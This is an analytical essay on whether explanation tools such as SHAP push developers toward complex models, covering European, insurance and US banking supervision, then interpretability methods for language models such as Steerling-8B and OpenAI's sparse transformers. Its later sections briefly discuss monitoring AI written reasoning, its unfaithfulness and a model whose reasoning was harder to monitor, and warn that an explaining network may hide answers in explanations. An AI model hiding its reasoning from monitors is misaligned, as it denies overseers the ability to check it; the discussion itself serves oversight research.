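Explanation tools may affect model choice mainly by helping developers persuade someone else, so a study of developers working alone might not show the effect. The study should therefore require some participants to get approval from a reviewer who can reject a model that nobody can explain. The software should also record who opens the explanations, since Chan's results suggest that many people won't.

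A real company would have difficulty withholding SHAP because anyone can download it for free. It could instead randomly choose which teams may submit SHAP charts to support a complex model, then record what the teams propose. Without random assignment, the evidence would be much harder to interpret. For example, a rise in the number of published papers using boosted trees since SHAP appeared could equally be due to better software for training the trees. Asking developers for their reasons might not help much either, since they could have come up with those reasons after making their choice.

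The second half of the experiment would be difficult to run on lending decisions, because lenders don't learn whether the applicants they declined would have repaid. The researchers could use records from a period when a lender approved almost everyone. They could also plant faults in the data, as Kaur and colleagues did, and count how many remain in the models people recommend.

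## How financial rules and banks tie complexity to explanation

Any bank can download SHAP, but its supervisor can decide whether a SHAP chart is enough to get a complex model approved. The chart doesn't help where the supervisor accepts only interpretable models. If the supervisor accepts any model that comes with an explanation, the bank can use boosted trees that it would otherwise have had to avoid.

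The table shows whether a lender may replace its scorecard with boosted trees under four invented policies.

| What the supervisor accepts | Trees slightly better, with SHAP | Trees much better, without SHAP | Trees much better, with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable models only | No | No | No |
| Any model with an explanation | Yes | No | Yes |
| A complex model with an explanation and a clear gain in accuracy | No | No | Yes |
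| A clearly better model, with extra safeguards if nobody can explain it | No | Yes | Yes |

SHAP affects whether a lender can use trees only where the supervisor requires an explanation. If the supervisor requires nothing else, the lender can use even trees that are barely better than the scorecard, as critics fear. If the trees must also be clearly better, the lender can use only the kind of model that defenders have in mind. Financial supervisors have published or discussed versions of all four policies, usually as guidance rather than law.

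### Capital models in Europe

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. A bank calculates how much it needs with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own models of how likely borrowers are to default. The largest banks in the euro area, which the European Central Bank supervises, used their own models for about 60 percent of their risk-weighted credit exposures in June 2024 (ECB, 2025).

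In July 2025 the ECB published a revised guide to these models, with a new section on machine learning. It wants the models to be adequately explainable and to ensure that "their performance justifies their complexity". A bank whose tree-based model barely outperforms its scorecard therefore can't rely on SHAP alone to justify using it. The ECB's June 2026 update kept the expectations for machine learning and only removed material on how much of an unused credit line a borrower is likely to draw before defaulting.

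*Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, describes how banks are expected to check and document complex models. Validators, who check models independently of the people who built them, must challenge whether a model's complexity is justified. They also test the model on borrowers and periods that its developers didn't use. The bank has to document its explanation tools, including their limitations, and reassess them at least once a year. Internal auditors should typically plan a detailed annual review of the more complex models.

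All these steps mean that trees take more work than a scorecard, and SHAP adds to that work because the bank has to check it too. So an explanation tool can be necessary for approval even though the total burden pushes the bank towards a simpler model.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common standards for EU banks, had already made similar recommendations for internal ratings-based (IRB) models, which banks use to calculate capital. *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023) advises banks to avoid complexity that doesn't significantly improve prediction, and to avoid unstructured data, such as free text, where conventional data predict about as well.

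Like Rudin's weaker proposal, the EBA's condition depends on how carefully the bank builds the simple model that the complex one has to beat. The EBA also doesn't define "significantly" numerically, so a bank whose tree-based model outperforms the simple one by 1 percentage point could argue that the improvement is significant or that it isn't.

A complex model's lead in accuracy can also shrink once the model is in use. The EBA warns that machine learning models are prone to overfitting, so they perform very well on the data they learned from but not on later borrowers. They may also react quickly to current economic conditions, which makes the capital a bank needs change rapidly. Comparing accuracy scores would not reveal these changes in capital, even if the bank made the comparison honestly.

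EU law requires the ratings behind a bank's capital calculation to play an essential role in approving loans. A bank therefore can't easily keep an interpretable model for its supervisor and use an unrelated one on customers, and expectations about capital models also affect lending. The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, and in 2023 the EBA expected the Act to affect capital models indirectly, through their link to lending.

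### A tool as the condition, and a waiver

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) gives explanation tools a more decisive role in the choice of model. According to the BIS paper on explainability, the IAIS's *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises that insurers could deploy complex systems provided that tools such as Shapley values or LIME accompany them. Where the risk is high or the tools have limitations, insurers could consider simpler models instead. They could also use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones.

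These are suggestions, because application papers offer advice and examples of good practice but no new requirements, according to the IAIS's *Draft Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2024).

Every explanation tool has limitations, so how far the advice favours simple models depends on how seriously an insurer takes those limitations. A supervisor can easily confirm that an insurer ran SHAP, but there is no universally accepted way to measure whether the result is correct, as the BIS paper notes.

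One of the IAIS examples shows how little an explanation might contain. The insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40 percent impact on the premium, vehicle type 30 percent and location 20 percent. The message leaves out the plus and minus signs of a SHAP explanation, so the customer can't tell whether driving history raised or lowered the premium, or how much another year without an accident would change it. An insurer with an additive model could answer both questions from the curve for driving history.

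The IAIS makes an exception for systems that handle images, text and video. It accepts that some of them may be hard to explain and thinks that, given their benefits, insurers can compensate with human oversight or careful data management. The exception is sensible because interpretable alternatives are scarcest for these kinds of data.

In the BIS paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, who give their own views and not the bank's, would allow exceptions more generally. They suggest that supervisors could require a readable model for critical decisions, or else a black box with sufficiently informative explanations, perhaps from several methods. Supervisors could also make developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones on substantially different inputs. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow some models that fall short of the explainability standard if those models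 perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones.

Such a waiver would apply only where the shortfall in explainability was limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the use was. The firm would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme conditions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a ban could prevent banks and insurers from managing risks effectively and serving customers better. They also mention doubts, in a Canadian report, that complex models always predict more accurately. If complex models do not predict more accurately from credit files, few credit models would qualify for a waiver.

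For capital calculations they suggest a compromise, in which complex models would face a stricter output floor. An output floor is a minimum amount of capital that applies however little the bank's own model asks for. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Capital the model asks for | Floor | Capital the bank must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | €78 million | €70 million | €78 million |
| Boosted trees, ordinary floor | €72 million | €70 million | €72 million |
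| Boosted trees, stricter floor | €72 million | €85 million | €85 million |

Under the ordinary floor, the trees require €6 million less capital than the scorecard. Under the stricter floor, they require €7 million more, so the bank has a financial reason to keep the scorecard for this purpose. If a set of SHAP charts could persuade the supervisor that the trees were explainable enough for the ordinary floor, the charts would reduce the bank's capital requirement by €13 million. The bank would therefore have a strong incentive to find a convincing explanation, whether or not it was faithful.

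Existing guidance already subjects opaque models to closer scrutiny in another way. According to the BIS paper, banks rate their models by risk and check the riskier ones more often and more thoroughly. A model that nobody can explain is likely to get a high rating if the bank uses it for something important, so the strictest requirements for understanding a model tend to apply where they are hardest to meet. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter about vendor models, which a firm must not treat as fit for purpose unless it fully understands them. A SHAP chart could help a firm meet that requirement only if the supervisor agreed that reading the chart amounted to full understanding.

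### What US agencies withdrew in April 2026

The BIS paper's list of American guidance is out of date. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve made the change for the banks it supervises in a letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a handbook for bank examiners and 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

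If a model was hard to assess for conceptual soundness, the handbook required someone to determine whether its level of explainability suited its use. Examiners were also supposed to check whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, and that more complex models need more rigorous testing. It never uses the word "explainability", but its discussion of conceptual soundness notes that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theory. A bank could read this as permission to present SHAP charts for boosted trees, but it could equally compare the trees with a scorecard and produce no explanation.

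The guidance has no equivalent of the ECB's expectation that a model's performance should justify its complexity. An American bank that follows the guidance will spend more on testing trees than a scorecard, but it doesn't have to show that the trees perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guidance does not cover the simplest methods, because its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A hand-written list of lending rules might fall outside the guidance, but a scorecard based on logistic regression probably would not.

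The bigger difference from Europe is that the Federal Reserve and the other agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance, whereas a large euro-area bank needs permission before it can use its own model to calculate its capital requirements. The US agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left generative AI out of it and announced that they would ask for information on how banks use AI.

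### The letter to a refused applicant

The duty to give reasons for refusing credit remains after these changes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, impose that duty. The model risk guidance is only advice, and the agencies add that they can still act against violations of law. A bank may therefore disregard their advice on testing boosted trees, but it must still be able to tell applicants why it refused them credit.

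This duty entitles an American applicant to reasons for one decision, while the ECB, in its expectations about capital, wants a bank's staff and supervisors to understand a model as a whole. SHAP was built to explain single decisions. Lenders can send a letter listing specific factors whether they use a scorecard or trees with explanations, and they don't have to prove that their model is more accurate than a simpler one. Of the four invented policies, this duty most resembles the one that accepts any model with an explanation.

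The duty to give reasons thus pushes lenders towards scorecards only while they doubt that other models can provide acceptable ones. FICO was describing this situation in 2017 when it said that lenders could not adopt machine learning without explanations. Once a lender trusts Shapley values to provide the reasons, the duty no longer pushes it towards a scorecard, even if a scorecard would have predicted just as well.

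Regulation B requires the reasons in the letter to relate to factors that the lender actually scored, so an invented reason would not comply. But the rule doesn't specify which of those factors should come first. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the top factor depended on the comparison group.

In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated processing. A lender might respond by having an employee make the final decision, and could then keep the same model. The employee would need some way to judge the model's advice, so the lender may buy an explanation tool. Chan's loan experiment suggests that the employee may still not look at it.

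### What firms report

The EBA based its 2023 report on a consultation that drew only 14 responses. Six came from individual financial institutions and advisory firms and eight from associations, some of which represent many banks. The EBA urges caution because the respondents had little experience with machine learning for capital models and were partly describing their plans.

Most institutions still used some form of regression for these models. Those that used more complex methods did so mainly to rank borrowers by risk or to build a rival model for checking the official one. Some used random forests and boosted trees to select the characteristics that go into a model. Complex methods therefore often supported another model rather than making the final calculation.

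When the EBA asked how firms made machine learning explainable, it got these answers:

| Measure | Share reported | Mentions, if there were 25 in total |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 40% | 10 |
| Better reporting and documentation | 28% | 7 |
| Graphical tools | 20% | 5 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 8% | 2 |

The EBA reports that 40 percent of respondents named Shapley values, but 40 percent of 14 respondents is 5.6. The listed percentages fit exactly if they are shares of 25 answers, with one answer left over. In that case, as many as 10 of the 14 respondents may have named Shapley values, a much larger proportion than the reported 40 percent. The list also includes documentation, which isn't a post-hoc explanation, so the full list overstates the use of explanation tools.

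According to the EBA, EU banks that use machine learning in credit mostly use it to decide on loans, and use it less to calculate capital. The EBA partly attributes this to doubts about whether the techniques can meet the capital rules. SHAP was equally available for both purposes, so having the tool evidently wasn't enough where banks were unsure that supervisors would approve the model. The rules probably don't explain the whole difference, though, because parts of the capital calculation require long historical records, which may not exist for newer kinds of data. The rules also don't exclude complex models entirely, since the BIS paper names an Italian bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, that has used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk.

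In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in Britain. According to the BIS paper, the most widely used explanation methods were SHAP and feature importance, which ranks characteristics by how much they affect a model's predictions overall. About half of the respondents only partially understood the AI technologies they used, because they relied on models from other companies. The vendors had chosen the model type for those systems, so the firms could only choose among vendors. An explanation tool also can't reveal training data details that a vendor keeps secret.

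A 2025 survey by the Institute of International Finance, a trade association, and the accounting firm EY found that explainability was the main AI issue that firms discussed with their regulators. This is good evidence that the subject matters to both sides, but it doesn't show what they said about it. Firms may have been asking for permission to use black-box models with explanations, or complaining that supervisors wouldn't accept the explanations.

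### Two histories behind one survey

Suppose a better survey asked 100 lenders which model they use and whether they have SHAP, and got these invented results:

| Model in use | With SHAP | Without SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 36 | 4 |
| Scorecard | 6 | 54 |

Among lenders with SHAP, 86 percent use trees, compared with 7 percent of those without it. This difference does not by itself show that the tool leads lenders to complex models.

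But the survey results don't show how many of the 40 lenders with trees use them because of SHAP. Perhaps all 40 chose trees for their accuracy, and 36 then installed SHAP because a supervisor asked for explanations. Without SHAP, they would have satisfied the supervisor with graphs and documentation and kept the trees. Or perhaps 25 of the 36 had been using scorecards and switched only when they could use SHAP to get trees approved. The survey results would be identical in both cases. Firms with complex models need explanation tools anyway, so we would expect a strong association even if the tools had no influence on the choice of model.

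The published figures are even less informative than this table would be. The EBA asked about explanations only for machine learning, so its percentages don't compare firms that have the tools with firms that don't. Respondents also knew that a supervisor would read their answers, and few firms would want to admit that they couldn't explain their models.

Knowing when each lender installed SHAP would help a little in judging whether the tool affected its choice of model. If the lender had already been using tree models for three years, SHAP is unlikely to have prompted the original choice, though it may be why the lender kept them. If the lender installed SHAP first, it may still have done so because it had already decided on trees.

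Changes in the rules offer a better way to test why explanation tools influence the choice of model. If they do so mainly because supervisors ask for explanations, access to a tool should matter less to American banks after April 2026 than before. Researchers should look for this drop in models that forecast losses on existing loans, because Regulation B still requires banks to give reasons for refusing new ones. Even there, a shift towards complex models could have several causes, because the agencies changed many things at once, including whether a bank faces criticism for ignoring the guidance.

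Because banks need the ECB's permission, the ECB could learn more from their applications. It could compare those from before and after July 2025, and record how much better each complex model was than its simpler alternative and whether the explanations affected its decision. Rejected and withdrawn applications would be especially useful because a survey of models in use leaves them out. The applications would still omit banks that kept a regression because they expected the ECB to refuse anything else.

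## The same choice for large language models

A bank that expects its supervisor to refuse boosted trees can keep using a regression. But if it wants software that drafts replies to customers' letters, it has no simple alternative such as a scorecard and needs a large language model. This is a neural network that has billions of adjustable numbers (parameters) and writes text in small pieces called tokens.

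Leonelli argued that large language models often have no readable substitute, but some developers now make a similar choice when deciding how to train a model. They can train an ordinary language model and study it afterwards, or train one under constraints that keep some of its parts readable. Neither model is interpretable in the way a scorecard is, because nobody can read all of it.

### Studying an ordinary model afterwards

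At each position in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A final layer turns this list into a score for every token the model could write next. Many post-hoc tools are meant to show what the hidden state contains. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of readable designs, post-hoc analysis has long been the default way to explain complex neural models.

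Suppose the bank worries that its model writes less generous replies to women. A researcher could train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the customer's sex from the hidden state. If the probe is right 95 percent of the time, the hidden state contains that information, but the model may not use it when writing replies. To test this, the researcher can alter the hidden state and see whether the replies change. According to the survey, such interventions solve part of the problem.

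A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers have found features that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to emotional states. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders with different random starting points find different features, and that random autoencoders match trained ones on some standard tests.

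Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text without special software, but it may not describe the computation that produced the answer. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI systems.

Probes and autoencoders need access to the model's hidden state. A bank that rents a model from a vendor can't use them unless the vendor provides that access, so it may have to rely on the vendor's description of the model.

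### Why a tool added later offers no guarantee

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built a language model called Steerling-8B to avoid these problems. They argue that ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text, not for keeping ideas in separate parts or responding sensibly when a word is missing. Post-hoc tools try to recover this structure on the assumption that it exists.

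A tool like SHAP measures a word's importance by replacing it with something neutral. If that replacement never appeared in the model's training data, the output may change because the input is unfamiliar, and the tool will wrongly attribute the change to the missing word. The team concedes that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle but claims that nobody can count on them. This does not rule out a tool that passes careful tests on a particular model.

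They also raise the problem of the Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well but may work quite differently. A fixed list of concepts would at least let people describe all these models in the same terms, though two models could still weight the same concept very differently.

### A model that adds up concepts

Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters. Between the hidden state $h$ and the final layer, the team inserted a step that splits $h$ into three parts:

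$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of concepts with names, such as a topic or a tone, and $\hat u$ is a weighted sum of concepts that the model formed during training and that have no names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave out. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = w_y\cdot\hat k + w_y\cdot\hat u + w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

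Here $w_y$ is the list of weights the final layer uses for that token. The last step therefore resembles an additive model, with concepts in place of credit characteristics.

The team needed labelled text to teach the model its named concepts. A language model tagged 44 million passages, and the team merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. A smaller model then labelled the training text. In a blind test, people rated how well concept names fitted characteristic words from the text. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts.

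That test covered only the list of names. To check whether the trained model uses each concept as its name suggests, the team had a language model rate how well the name matched the tokens that the concept favours most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

Steerling offers three kinds of attribution, or ways of tracing an output to its sources:

| Attribution | What the user sees | How the model produces it |
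|---|---|---|
| Concepts | How much each concept added to the output | Exact sum from the formula above |
| Input | Which words in the prompt mattered | Gradients, measured from a "hidden word" marker |
| Training data | Passages that resemble the output | Similarity search over about 11 billion passages |

Steerling learns by restoring words that the training software has replaced with a marker. The calculation starts from this marker, which avoids the strange-input problem at that point because the model saw the marker in training. But the method then adds up the score's sensitivity at points between the marker and the real word. The team describes these points as states the model trained on, although training replaces whole tokens with the marker and doesn't blend the two. Hiding each word in turn and rerunning the model would be slower but would avoid the blends.

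The similarity search is less clearly faithful, as the team acknowledges. It finds passages like the output, but the model might have written the same thing without seeing them. The search also uses an index that a different model produced, with a small network to translate between the two. It therefore does not meet the team's own condition for a guarantee, that the search use the representation behind the prediction.

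### What the exact sum leaves out

The concept attribution is arithmetically exact, but the three parts would add up to the original hidden state even if the concepts were random, because the residual is defined as the remainder. The attribution is informative only if the concepts contribute more than the residual and are named correctly.

The team reports that concepts account for about 88 percent of the total size of the contributions, ignoring plus and minus signs. Suppose that, for one token, the named concepts add 4 points, the unnamed concepts subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, for a score of 2. Concepts then account for 7 of 8 points, or 87.5 percent. But the named concepts account for only 4 of the 8, and removing the residual would halve the score.

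There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. Finding out what an unnamed concept stands for means studying it after training, which is again post-hoc explanation.

A concept's name can also be incomplete. The team gives the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The bank could see that "account fees" drove a reply and miss that the concept also contained information about the customer's sex. A scorecard doesn't have this problem, because its "utilisation" item contains only utilisation.

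Most of the network's computation is still hidden. The bank could see that "account fees" contributed to a reply, but not how the model decided that the letter was about fees. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, a 2024 position paper by Andreas Madsen and colleagues, made the same criticism of earlier readable designs. Madsen is also an author of the Steerling paper, which accepts this limit and promises guarantees only for particular questions about an output.

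An early test shows that building a concept into a model doesn't determine how the model will behave. After the main training run, the team tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to the hidden states in its later layers. About a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the team applied the direction. The model's training had not included this kind of change. Further training that did include it raised the combined score for expressing the concept and writing well from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about the same as the earlier model scored when the team named the concept in the prompt.

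### What Steerling gives up

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with older open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

| Version | Steerling's average score | Range of the other models | Average of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 51.6 | 48.2 to 67.3 | 57.8 |
| After instruction training | 33.6 | 27.9 to 55.4 | 45.4 |

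The two rows come from different tests and slightly different sets of models. In the first row, Steerling is about 11 percent below the average, close to the "approximately 10%" the team reports. In the second row, which covers the version a bank would use to answer letters, it is 26 percent below.

This comparison can't show how much readability alone reduces performance, because Steerling also had less training than the models it was compared with. The team also attributes some of the weaker results to its own choices, such as hiding too many words late in training and including too little mathematics and code.

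The team made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept step, on the same data and across a thousandfold range of computing power. Among models that write from left to right, ten times as much computing power cut the prediction error by about 13 percent without the concept step and 15 percent with it. Among models that restore hidden words, as Steerling does, the figures were about 11 and 15 percent. So the added error from making a model readable didn't grow with scale in these runs.

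Every readable model included the same list of concepts, which took up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model and 4 percent in Steerling. As the team points out, this put the small readable models at a disadvantage that larger ones mostly avoid. The steeper improvement therefore doesn't mean that readable models would eventually win. These pairs also don't measure any loss in performance from giving up left-to-right text generation, which the team did partly to make input attribution possible.

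Labelling the training text also takes extra computing power, though probably not much. By a rough calculation, running the labelling model over 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 2 percent of the computing power needed to train Steerling.

The clearest sign of a trade-off is the team's decision to keep the residual. A modest degree of readability took away little capability, but a stricter one would have meant removing the residual so that every prediction went through the concepts. In a test on a smaller model, removing it reduced capability too much.

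### OpenAI's sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the inner workings readable as well in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between its parts. The researchers forced most weights to zero during training, so each part connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights stayed nonzero.

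Researchers trained small models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code about equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One part detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A later part finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the quotation.

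Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made that mistake, as did ordinary models of similar capability. Reading the circuit therefore made it possible to predict a failure on inputs nobody had tried, which could not be done from the SHAP chart for models A and B.

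This is much deeper than anything Steerling provides, but it takes far more resources. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce a model as capable as the leading ones. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

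A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether people can explain single weights. It examined an OpenAI-style sparse model trained on code, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and another small ordinary model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary ones. This supports the claim that sparsity helps, but it isn't evidence that sparsity will work in a model large enough to answer a bank's letters.

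### General tools and a middle way

Defenders of post-hoc tools can reply, as Madsen and colleagues described the position in 2024, that most research pursues predictive performance alone, so people who design readable models are always catching up. A general tool, however, can be applied to today's strongest model and to the one that replaces it.

The OpenAI work partly supports this reply. Gao and colleagues cite other researchers who traced circuits in commercial models, which no sparse model could have replaced. But the method couldn't fully explain how those models direct attention from one word to another.

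Gao and colleagues also used a sparse model as an explanation tool. They trained one alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, with colons, had a weaker effect. Rudin objected that a perfect surrogate could replace the black box. But this sparse surrogate would need at least 100 times as much compute to run, so even a perfect one would be useful mainly as an explanation.

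The 2024 paper proposed a middle way, keeping the general-purpose model but training it so that explanations of it become faithful or easy to check. In the first of three versions, developers train the model to suit an explanation method. This can go wrong when a second network produces the explanation, because that network may learn to hide the answer in the explanation.

Another version trains the model to handle missing words, so that anyone can test an explanation by hiding the words it lists. Suppose a model assigns a 90 percent probability that a letter is a complaint, and an explanation lists three words as the reason. If hiding those words lowers the probability to 30 percent, while hiding three random words lowers it only to 85 percent, the listed words matter to the prediction. In a model without this training, the drop might only reflect how unusual the gaps are. Researchers have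 trained existing language models this way without redesigning them, and Steerling's hidden-word marker extends the idea to a model's initial training.

The last version asks the model to explain itself in words. Madsen and colleagues considered this dangerous without solid evidence that the explanations are faithful, because people can't see how the model works and train it to produce explanations that sound right.

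The version with missing words is probably the most practical for a deployer, because a firm could adapt an existing model instead of paying to train a new one. But the firm would only get a way to check explanations of which words mattered, not anything like the quotation-mark circuit.

### Whether the tools draw effort away from readable designs

Post-hoc tools could affect the choice earlier, by attracting the researchers and money that might otherwise have produced readable language models. The Steerling paper comes close to this view when it describes a standard workflow in which developers train the most capable model they can and reverse-engineer it afterwards. But like Zapata Gonzalez on tabular data, it attributes the choice to a belief that readability must weaken a model, rather than to the tools.

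The 2024 paper suggests that its middle way received little attention "likely due to favoritism towards existing paradigms". Those paradigms include both readable designs and post-hoc tools, so the paper isn't claiming that one took resources from the other. Its remark about catching up suggests that the competition for resources came from the much larger effort to improve performance.

The dominance of post-hoc research also doesn't show whether post-hoc tools draw researchers away from designing interpretable models. Suppose a laboratory has nine people studying finished models and one designing interpretable ones. If post-hoc tools had never worked, the nine might have designed interpretable models too, or they might have worked on making models more capable.

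There are also signs that the tools help readable designs. Steerling's input attribution uses a post-hoc method, and its steering builds on work with ordinary models. The bridges in the OpenAI study are a form of sparse autoencoder, and the study's first author, Leo Gao, had earlier led a paper on scaling up autoencoders. Andreas Madsen wrote a survey of post-hoc methods before he worked on Steerling. These few examples can't rule out an overall loss of funding, but they count against treating the two kinds of research as rivals for the same people.

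### When a tool gets weaker

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 even though, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This shows that a developer may release an opaque model even when one of the tools for overseeing it becomes less reliable. OpenAI may not have had a readable alternative of similar capability, however, since its own researchers had written that their sparse design was unlikely to reach that level.

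The release also does not show that the tool was irrelevant. OpenAI still monitors the model's reasoning, alongside other safeguards, and wants auditing methods that go beyond reading it. To learn whether the tool affected the decision, we would need to know what OpenAI would have done if none of the model's reasoning had been readable.
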